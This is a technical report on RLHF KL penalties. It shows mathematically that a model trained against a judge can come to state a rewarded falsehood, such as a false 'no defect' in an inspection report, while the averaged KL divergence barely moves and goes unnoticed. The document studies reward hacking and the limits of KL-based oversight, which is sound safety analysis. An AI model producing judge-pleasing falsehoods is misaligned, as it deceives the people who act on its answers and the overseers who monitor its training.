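# Why a small KL divergence from an honest model can still allow consequential deception

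## What is a KL penalty, and why might it be expected to keep a model honest?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as its outputs become less like those of an earlier, fixed model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give highly rewarded answers. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure of difference in 1951.

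*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model using the reward model's scores as the reward. Other developers have a language model grade the answers directly. Here, "judge" means the person, reward model or language model whose verdict supplies the reward.

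A judge often cannot check everything in an answer. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, and the model writes a thousand words ending in a clear yes. The judge can see that the answer is fluent and confident and that the proposed mechanism sounds plausible, but checking the conclusion might require a literature search the judge has no time for. A false reassurance that reads well can then receive as much reward as a true answer, or more if the true answer is full of qualifications. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. Lambert observes that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

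In the pharmacist's case, the decision depends on one sentence, the crucial claim. In this report, deception is consequential when the crucial claim is false, the judge accepts it, and a reader acts on it. The model need not represent the claim as false or aim to mislead anyone. A model that has only learned which sentences judges accept can do the same harm to the patient.

### Policies, KL divergence and nats

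A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. A policy π is the resulting distribution over outputs for a given prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability of y under π. The reward, r(x, y), is usually a single number for the complete output.

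The penalty measures how far the trained policy, π, is from the reference policy, π_ref. The trained policy is the model that developers are optimising, while the reference policy stays fixed. According to Lambert, the reference policy is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence between them is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, taken over outputs of the trained policy:

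KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The log ratio for "yes" is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, which is negative because "yes" has become less likely. For "no" it is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The trained policy produces each output half the time, so the KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51 nats.

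Log ratios that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. An output that becomes e (about 2.7) times more likely has a log ratio of one nat. A tenfold increase is 2.3 nats, and a thousandfold increase is 6.9.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the reference policy's outputs instead gives 0.37 nats in the same example. The penalty uses the version called the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's outputs and therefore grows large when that policy puts substantial probability on outputs the reference policy would almost never give.

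Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model because there are too many possible outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, in which training code samples outputs from the trained policy and adds up an estimate for each token. On average, this total equals the divergence for the whole output. Some training logs show an average per token instead, which is much smaller when the output is long.

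### A penalty sets a price and a budget sets a limit

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible on average over prompts:

J(π) = E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β is the weight on the penalty, and a larger β holds the trained policy closer to the reference. In the two-output example, suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to "no" and 0 to "yes". The reference policy then has an expected reward of 0.1 and no penalty. Moving to even odds raises the expected reward to 0.5. With β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.05, so the objective rises from 0.1 to 0.45. With β = 1 the penalty is 0.51, so the objective falls to about −0.01, and only a smaller shift towards "no" would raise it. Doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving β.

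When developers fix β, they set how much extra reward is needed to offset each additional nat of divergence, but they don't know in advance how far the model will diverge. A KL budget is a limit on the total divergence, in nats, over a whole output, though Lambert also uses the phrase for the divergence that training actually produces. For a single prompt, varying β and varying the limit give the same family of best policies, so the same mathematics applies to both. But if the judge's reward for some output increases, the best policy under a fixed β may diverge further, while under a binding budget the total divergence stays the same.

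Some methods fall between the two. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, adjusts the weight during training to steer the divergence towards a target. The weight starts at 0.001, and the target KL is 0.01. However, *ReNCE* measures the divergence between the previous policy and the current one, which limits how fast the model changes but not its total distance from the starting model.

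Developers can also change the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies "reference resets", in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy in round i is the one that a penalty of β/i towards the original reference would produce, so by the tenth round the effective penalty is a tenth of the nominal β. A policy can therefore have a small divergence from the latest reference and still be far from the model that someone first judged to be honest.

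Theorems about the best policy under a KL penalty describe the objective above, but a given training run may only approximate it, depending on how the penalty is implemented. Shah and colleagues find that subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the same quantity to the training loss instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the term exerts no systematic pull towards the reference. A third variant, common in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another), does pull the model towards the reference, but its gradient is a biased version of the intended one.

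### Use of the penalty in 2025 and 2026

Lambert writes that most implementations of RLHF, which bases the reward on human preferences, still include a KL penalty towards a reference policy as of 2026. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems in areas such as mathematics and code, often with a reward for a correct final answer. Many of these projects, however, dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer, and Lambert connects the change to rewards that were harder to exploit.

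The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation of GRPO, lists β, the weight on the KL term, as 0 by default and describes leaving the term out as common practice. At that setting the software also doesn't log the divergence, so a developer who accepts the defaults isn't shown how far the model has moved. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs on an Nvidia model, none of which had a KL term, on tasks that include software engineering, tool use and charts.

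When this kind of training includes a KL penalty, the penalty's weight is often very small. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, used a weight of β = 0.001. *Euston* (2026), a project to reduce a model's sycophancy in mathematics, used the same value and describes it as low enough to give the policy substantial freedom. These weights are only loosely comparable, because reward scales differ and some implementations average the penalty over tokens.

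One reason for small weights is that large ones can stop a model from learning. Huang and colleagues took a mathematics model just before its accuracy on held-out competition problems began to fall, and continued training it with different values of β. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. *LAPO* (2026) reports that a method with no KL penalty achieved accuracy gains of 7% to 15% on a mathematics benchmark over GRPO with one. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites other work in which carefully designed KL terms helped both reasoning and stability.

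Dropping the KL penalty is riskier for honesty when a judge has to read and score the answers, because the model can then earn reward by persuading the judge. *Euston* gives a reward of 1 when the model's final "True" or "False" matches a known label and 0 otherwise, so persuasive text gains nothing. Dropping the penalty there removes one protection, but the reward is already hard to game. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also has a default KL weight of zero, even though it trains models against language-model judges on tasks without checkable answers.

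### The argument for staying close to an honest model

A KL penalty might be expected to protect honesty if the reference policy answers truthfully most of the time. The reference policy also makes mistakes, but nobody has optimised it against this judge, so there is no special reason for its mistakes to be the ones this judge finds convincing. A trained policy with zero divergence from the reference would produce the same distribution of answers and be equally honest. If the divergence is small enough, the frequency of any given kind of statement, including false ones, cannot have changed much, though how small it must be is a quantitative question.

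Staying close to the reference model also makes the judge more reliable, because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers and its scores are more trustworthy for text that resembles them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes part of the success of reference resets to this effect, since the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. Without a penalty, the theoretically optimal policy puts all its probability on the outputs the judge scores highest. If a false answer to the pharmacist scores highest, that policy gives it every time.

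A KL penalty also rules out outputs that the reference policy can never produce. If π_ref(y|x) is zero and π(y|x) is not, the log ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. Any finite penalty or budget therefore keeps such an output impossible. Shah and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the trained policy within the support of the reference, the set of outputs to which the reference gives nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak for language models. A standard model computes next-token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so almost any sentence, true or false, has some small probability under the reference.

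The argument is strongest for failures that look strange. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms of over-optimizing for reward. A competent reference policy would almost never write these, so the log ratio is very large and even a modest β discourages them.

A false statement about a drug interaction can be as fluent as the rest of the answer, and a mostly honest reference policy will already produce it occasionally. Huang and colleagues point out that the reverse KL penalises a policy only for outputs that are unlikely under the reference, so a policy can settle on a narrow set of patterns with little penalty if the reference already contains them. They are concerned with shortcuts in mathematical reasoning, but the same holds for false statements, because the penalty depends on how much likelier an output has become,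 not on whether it is true. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward (exponential tilting). Whether an honest reference keeps the trained model honest therefore depends on how rare the falsehood was under the reference and how much more the judge rewards it than the truth.

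## What does the best policy under a KL penalty do to a rare falsehood?

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of a falsehood by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward the judge gives the false version over the true one. If the reference policy writes a certain falsehood once in a thousand answers and the judge scores it clearly higher than the true version, the falsehood can stay rare at β = 0.2 but appear in almost every answer at β = 0.05.

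### Rewriting the objective

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and assume a finite number of possible outputs. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where both sums run over all outputs y. Taking −β outside combines the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

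J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the denominator with Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore the exponentially tilted reference, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

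Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the optimum in much this way, without calculus and using no property of KL divergence except that it is never negative. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula in a more familiar way, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to Dymetman, control theorists had the same result by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

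The last line of the derivation also shows that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly its KL divergence from π* times the penalty weight, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out. (That paper uses β for the inverse of the weight, so its formula divides by β.) A training run that improves the objective therefore moves the policy closer to the tilted distribution, whatever algorithm it uses.

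*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that, under a KL budget, the best policy is tilted just strongly enough to use the whole budget.

### The odds rule

Z is too large a sum to calculate for a real model, but dividing one output's probability by another's cancels it. For a false output f and a true output t,

π*(f) / π*(t) = [ π_ref(f) / π_ref(t) ] × exp( (r(f) − r(t)) / β )

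Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* to study how sharply training concentrates a policy on a few answers. They call the exponent the sharpness factor. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the exponent is 1,000, so the optimal policy's odds are about 2 × 10^434 times the reference odds.

The rule extends from single outputs to whole classes. Divide all possible answers into those that make a false claim and those that make the true one. If every answer in a class earns the same reward, the class probabilities obey the same equation:

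odds of the falsehood under π* = odds under π_ref × exp(Δ/β)

If the judge can't tell the two versions apart, Δ is zero and the falsehood stays as common as it was. If the judge prefers the truth, Δ is negative and optimisation makes the falsehood rarer.

### An inspection report with one false sentence

Suppose an engineer has found a crack in a pressure vessel, and a language model turns the engineer's notes into a 2,000-token inspection report. One sentence, the crucial claim, says whether the inspection found a defect. With probability p = 0.001, the reference policy writes that the inspection found no defect. Otherwise, it gets the sentence right. The judge sees only the finished report and scores the false version 0.9 and the accurate one 0.4, so Δ = 0.5. The judge's reasons for these scores don't affect the calculation.

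At β = 0.1, the odds rule multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 999 by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The new odds are 0.149, a probability of 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Falsehood rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.0724 | 998 | 50% | 2.76 |
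| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.02 | 7 × 10^10 | almost 100% | 6.9 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the falsehood eleven times more common, and halving it again makes the falsehood the normal output. The rise is sharp because β divides the reward inside an exponential. In logarithms, the rule becomes

log odds under π* = ln[ p/(1−p) ] + Δ/β

In this example, the first term is −6.9, and the second is 2.5 at β = 0.2, 5 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.05. The falsehood is rare when the sum of the two terms is well below zero and nearly universal when it is well above zero. Its probability rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.106 to 0.055.

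The two versions are equally likely when Δ/β equals ln[(1−p)/p], which is nearly ln(1/p) for a rare falsehood. The falsehood becomes the more likely answer once its reward advantage Δ, divided by β, exceeds this threshold.

The penalty does restrain the policy before that point. At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote the falsehood would receive a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 0.21. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.40, and the optimum scores 0.41. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always writing the falsehood falls to 0.35, and the net score rises to 0.555, just below the optimum of 0.557.

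Developers use weights in this range. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* searched values from 0.03 to 0.15 for an ordinary KL penalty in its experiments with learned reward models. Some reasoning projects use a weight of 0.001, which would give an exponent of 500 with the example's reward gap of 0.5. The falsehood would then become the usual answer even if its reference probability were 10^−200.

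Real judges score some false reports higher than others, and exponential tilting increases the probability of the highest-scoring ones the most. Suppose a tenth of the false reports are so well worded that the judge gives them 1.0 instead of 0.9. The average reward for a false report rises by only 0.01, which on its own would raise the odds of a false report by 22% at β = 0.05. The odds actually rise by 64%, and the well-worded versions grow from 10% of the false reports to 45%, so the false reports also become more persuasive on average.

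Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of any two reports that the judge scores equally, whether they are accurate or false. If the score depends only on the crucial claim, the trained policy's false reports read exactly like the reference policy's but appear far more often.

### The price of a more frequent falsehood

The KL column in the table follows from a general formula for the cheapest way to raise an event's probability. Suppose a policy writes the falsehood with probability q, and the reference writes it with probability p. The total divergence splits into two parts. One comes from the changed balance between false and true reports, and the other from any change in the mix of reports within each class. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero if the policy scales every report in a class by the same factor. The minimum price, in nats, is therefore

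price(p → q) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[ (1−q)/(1−p) ]

Dymetman proves a more general version of this result, showing that among all distributions with a given average value of some quantity, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the reference. Here the quantity is 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one, so its average is the falsehood rate. No other policy with the same falsehood rate has a smaller divergence from the reference.

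| Reference probability | Price of 10% | Price of 50% | Price of 90% | Price of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.82 |

The last column is ln(1/p), because when q reaches 1, the second term of the formula vanishes and the first becomes 1 × ln(1/p). The policy then writes only false reports, so the average log ratio is the log ratio for false reports, whose total probability has risen from p to 1. When q is below 1, the KL divergence is roughly q ln(1/p) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the coin is fair.

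The KL divergence needed to produce a falsehood at a given rate rises with the logarithm of its rarity in the reference model. Making the falsehood ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the divergence needed to produce it in every report, and only 1.15 nats to that needed to produce it in half of them. Even filtering out 90% of a reference model's existing falsehoods, which would be a major achievement, would only slightly increase the divergence needed to bring each one back.

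In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to correct answers in mathematical training, where a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from one that passes a check. If only one attempt in N succeeds, raising the success rate to a target η requires a KL divergence of about η ln N nats, minus the entropy correction. They treat this divergence as a source of instability and prefer to train on corrected versions of failed attempts. The formula gives the same divergence for a correct proof and a false safety claim with the same reference probability and target rate, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the false claim also makes the proof harder to learn.

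In the inspection example, if the crucial claim is the only thing that affects the reward, a budget of 2.76 nats leads to a falsehood rate of 50% for any positive Δ, whether the judge's preference is 0.5 or 0.005. This is because the policy has nothing else to use its budget on. In a real report, the policy would have to divide those nats between the false sentence and everything else the judge rewards, such as better prose and a clearer layout.

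### What a budget rules out

The price formula also gives a guarantee. If the total divergence is at most b nats, then q ln(1/p) can exceed b by no more than the entropy correction, which is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

q ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove this inequality for any event and any pair of distributions. Their proof first reduces each distribution to the probability it gives the event. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) gives a slightly tighter version with ln(1 + 1/p) in the denominator, but the difference is negligible for rare events.

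Suppose the reference policy writes the false reassurance once in a million reports, and the KL divergence from it is limited to 1 nat. The bound on how often the new policy can write the falsehood is (1 + 0.69)/13.8, or 12%. Solving the KL formula exactly gives 9.5%. At least nine reports in ten will therefore be accurate, whatever the judge rewards and however skilful the optimiser is.

A 1-nat budget is still a weak guarantee for a safety-critical sentence, since it allows a one-in-a-million falsehood to reach a rate of 9.5%, which is 95,000 times the original. For a falsehood that starts at one in a thousand, the same budget allows 22%, so making the falsehood a thousand times rarer cuts the permitted rate by only a little more than half.

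The same change in rarity can matter more when the penalty weight is fixed. At β = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, the best policy tells the one-in-a-thousand falsehood 96% of the time, but the one-in-a-million falsehood only 2.2% of the time. The rarer falsehood's crossover is at β = 0.036 instead of 0.072, so halving β would cancel the benefit of a reference model that tells the falsehood a thousand times less often.

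The simple bound isn't useful at either end of the range of budgets. With a budget of zero, it still allows a rate of ln 2/ln(1/p), which is 10% for the one-in-a-thousand falsehood, although a policy with no divergence can't have changed. Small budgets therefore require the exact formula. At the other end, the bound exceeds 100% once b is larger than ln(1/p) − ln 2, which is 6.2 nats for the one-in-a-thousand falsehood. At that budget, the policy can write the falsehood in about 93% of reports.

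Developers usually measure divergence as an average over many prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality still holds after this averaging, so the average divergence limits the average falsehood rate, but not the rate on any one prompt. Suppose 100 inspections each have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a false report, and the judge prefers the false version in just one of them. An average of 0.07 nats per prompt is enough to make that report false every time while the other 99 don't change.

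### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers can also optimise against a judge without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This procedure has no KL penalty, but n limits how far the resulting policy can move from the reference policy.

For many years, papers gave the divergence between best-of-n and the reference as ln n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and is not exact in general. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the judge prefers one of them. As n grows, the policy settles on the preferred output and its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. Mroueh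 later gave a second proof of the bound that also covers judges that give different answers the same score.

In the inspection example, a false report always outscores a true one, so best-of-n returns a false report whenever at least one of the n samples is false, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. If the judge gives all false reports one score and all true reports another, and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy with a β that depends on n.

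| n | Falsehood rate | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 3.62 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.71 | 5.91 | 0.067 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 6.37 | 7.01 | 0.051 |

The actual divergence is far below the bound in the upper rows because a judge who gives only two scores leaves most of the selection to chance. A judge who also distinguished finely among the accurate reports would raise the divergence towards the bound without changing the falsehood rate. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when every answer has a different score and each answer is so improbable that the model is unlikely to write it twice. Long reports easily satisfy the second condition.

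Unlike tilting, best-of-n uses only the judge's ranking, not the size of the score differences, so a false report that scores 0.401 against 0.400 wins as reliably as one that scores 0.9. But best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was. With 16 samples, the one-in-a-thousand falsehood can't exceed 1.6%, however high its score, whereas a KL penalty sets no such limit.

It is less certain how closely the two methods agree in general. Mroueh bounds the distance between best-of-n and the tilted policy for rewards within a fixed range, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. For the inspection example at β = 0.05, the bound is about 11,000 nats, which is too large to be useful. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) reviews earlier work that found the methods agree as n becomes very large, but not necessarily at practical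 values of n. It also describes soft best-of-n, a variant that picks each sample with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) instead of always picking the highest-reward sample. The distance between soft best-of-n and the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared best-of-n with exponential tilting over a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Both methods optimised an imperfect reward model, and a separate "gold" reward measured the true quality of the results. Gold reward followed the same square-root-logarithmic growth curve under both methods, which supports treating them as closely related.

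A checker's approval is also weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the model needed more samples to get it. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of accepted solutions are wrong. If it is right only 5% of the time, about 49% are. Rao and colleagues tested this pattern on mathematics problems, which they grouped by how many attempts the model needed before its automatic checker accepted a solution. Human experts then re-examined a random sample of the accepted solutions and found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. When two language models graded the solutions, the error rates followed the same trend but were far lower, at most 24%.

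### Repeatedly resetting the reference

By the tilting formula, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies every output's probability by exp(r(y)/β) again, so k such rounds with reference resets act like one round with β divided by k. The inspection example, with β = 0.2 in every round, shows how mild each step can look.

| Round | Falsehood rate | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
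|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.72 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.29 | 6.43 |

Each round's policy diverges from its own reference by at most 0.72 nats, and the four divergences sum to 1.22 nats. But the policy is now 6.43 nats from the model that was right 999 times in 1,000. KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and last. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same build-up in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

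The equivalence holds for optimal policies, but in one experiment resets worked better than it predicts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, once with β = 0.06 and once with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. After about 1,200 steps, when the calculation predicts a match, both runs scored similarly on the reward model used for training. A stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rated the run with resets significantly higher. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k on the same schedule also helped, but less. The paper attributes the difference to training within each round, where long periods of settling seem to lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate.

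That result weakens any claim that resets must do as much damage as a low β. The concern remains for a falsehood that the reward model consistently scores above the truth, because settling into a region with stable scores wouldn't change the sign of Δ.

### How closely training approaches the optimum

Jia and colleagues stress that the tilted policy is an idealised target and that the odds rule doesn't determine how fast a training run approaches it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, varying the reward gap and β to give sharpness factors of 200, 2,000 and 5,000. The runs with larger factors plateaued sooner. The run with the smallest factor learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy, although its optimal policy would still have put nearly all its probability on correct answers. A falsehood rate calculated from β may therefore be higher than the rate a run has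 reached when training stops.

Practical algorithms also change the effective reward. GRPO commonly divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. If one of eight inspection reports is false and scores 0.5 higher than the other seven, the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the gap becomes about 3. If the KL weight stays the same, training reinforces the false report much more strongly than it would with the raw scores. Many algorithms also clip large updates, which limits the change at each step but doesn't alter its direction. Jia and colleagues measure the change in log odds that an update actually produces, because the nominal β doesn't reliably predict it.

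A very rare falsehood may never receive a reward because the model never writes it during training. Rao and colleagues give the chance that an output with probability ρ appears at least once in N samples as 1 − (1−ρ)^N. In a run that generates 256,000 inspection reports, the one-in-a-thousand falsehood would appear about 256 times even if its probability never rose, which gives the optimiser many chances to reinforce it. The one-in-a-million falsehood has only a 23% chance of appearing even once.

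For the rarest falsehoods, this failure to explore can protect honesty at penalty weights that would not protect it on their own. This protection is unreliable because a language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so rewarding confident wording in other reports could make a false reassurance more likely before the model has ever written one. Longer training runs also give it more opportunities to appear. Once it appears and earns a high score, the next update makes the model more likely to produce it again.

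## Why does changing one claim in a long answer barely move the average?

One false claim barely moves the average because the divergence it adds falls on only a few tokens, and the average divides that divergence by the length of the answer. In the inspection example at β = 0.05, the best policy writes the false sentence in 96% of reports and diverges from the reference by 6.4 nats. Over a 2,000-token report, that averages 0.003 nats per token.

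### How the total divides among tokens

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios:

ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = Σ_t ln[ π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the text before it. Averaging the left side over outputs of the trained policy gives the KL divergence. On the right, hold the earlier text fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at that point. So

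KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL( π(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t) ) ]

By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a sequence exactly equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Tang and Munos (2025) call this the "expected sum of token-level KLs" in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The earlier text in each term comes from the trained policy, so a difference between the policies after text that the trained policy never writes adds nothing to the total.

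Suppose the crucial claim in the inspection report turns on one token. After "The inspection found", the next token is either "no" or "a", and then comes "defect". The reference policy gives "no" a probability of 0.001, and the trained policy gives it 0.957. The divergence at that token is

0.957 × ln(0.957/0.001) + 0.043 × ln(0.043/0.999) = 6.4 nats

If the two policies agree at the other 1,999 positions, those terms are zero, so the total for the report is also 6.4 nats. The per-token divergence is this total divided by 2,000.

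### A harmless change can cost more than the falsehood

Now suppose training also makes the prose slightly more formal. At each token, the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two suitable words, and the trained policy uses the more formal one 57% of the time. Each shift adds about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. No reader would object to any of these shifts, but over 2,000 tokens they add 20 nats, three times as much as the false sentence does.

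Averaging over prompts further shrinks the falsehood's contribution to the KL divergence. The engineer finds a crack in only a few vessels, and "no defect" is true of the rest. If 1% of prompts concern a cracked vessel, the falsehood adds 0.01 × 6.4 = 0.064 nats to the average divergence per report.

| Change from the reference policy | Total per report (nats) | Per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence in 96% of reports | 6.4 | 0.0032 |
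| Slightly more formal wording throughout | 20 | 0.0100 |
| Formal wording, plus the falsehood on 1% of prompts | 20.06 | 0.01003 |

The model now gives a false all-clear for 96% of cracked vessels, but the average has risen only from 0.0100 to 0.01003. A developer who watched only the average could not detect that rise in a batch of ordinary size because of sampling noise. The formal wording alone gives the log ratio of a single report a standard deviation of about 6 nats. The average over 1,024 reports therefore has a standard error of about 0.2 nats, which is three times the falsehood's contribution.

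The developer would see the change clearly in the same data by looking at individual tokens. When the trained policy writes "no" about a cracked vessel, that token has a log ratio of 6.9, while the changes in wording never produce a log ratio larger than 0.16 in either direction. Caps on individual tokens rely on this difference.

### Summed penalties and averaged penalties

The standard training objective subtracts β times the total divergence, so a small per-token average on a chart doesn't imply a small penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the false sentence is 0.05 × 6.4 = 0.32, whether the report has 200 tokens or 20,000. The falsehood rates calculated earlier from the odds rule therefore don't depend on the report's length. When the falsehood wins under a summed penalty, it wins because the judge's extra reward outweighs the full penalty.

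Length matters when the training code averages the penalty over tokens but doesn't divide the reward by the number of tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses such an objective to train a small model to answer questions in languages such as Korean and Thai from English documents. The penalty is the small model's divergence from a larger, fixed teacher model, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The reward is a score for the whole answer, and part of it comes from a language-model judge.

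With the same form and a weight β of 0.05, the false sentence in the inspection report would add a penalty of 0.00016 and raise the expected reward by 0.48. For reports of a fixed length, averaging over 2,000 tokens is the same as dividing β by 2,000. The exponent in the odds rule rises from 10 to 20,000, and the developer would need to set β to 100 to match the effect of the penalty before averaging. If length can vary, the model can also reduce its penalty by writing more.

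An averaged penalty can still be useful against failures that affect much of an answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* focuses mainly on the risk that the model will slip into English. Training on the reward alone sometimes reduced the share of answers in the right language by up to 27 percentage points, and the teacher penalty prevented those drops. A long stretch in the wrong language can raise the divergence at many tokens, but one wrong finding in an otherwise ordinary report may raise it at only one token.

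Dividing the whole loss by length, by contrast, shrinks the reward and KL terms together if both are inside the same average. The crucial claim in a long report then gets a smaller update, but the amount of reward that offsets one nat of KL stays the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to do this division. GRPO divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in that answer, while a variant called DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group of answers. In a group with one answer of 500 tokens and another of 2,000, GRPO gives each token in the shorter answer four times the weight of each token in the longer one, while DAPO weights all tokens equally.

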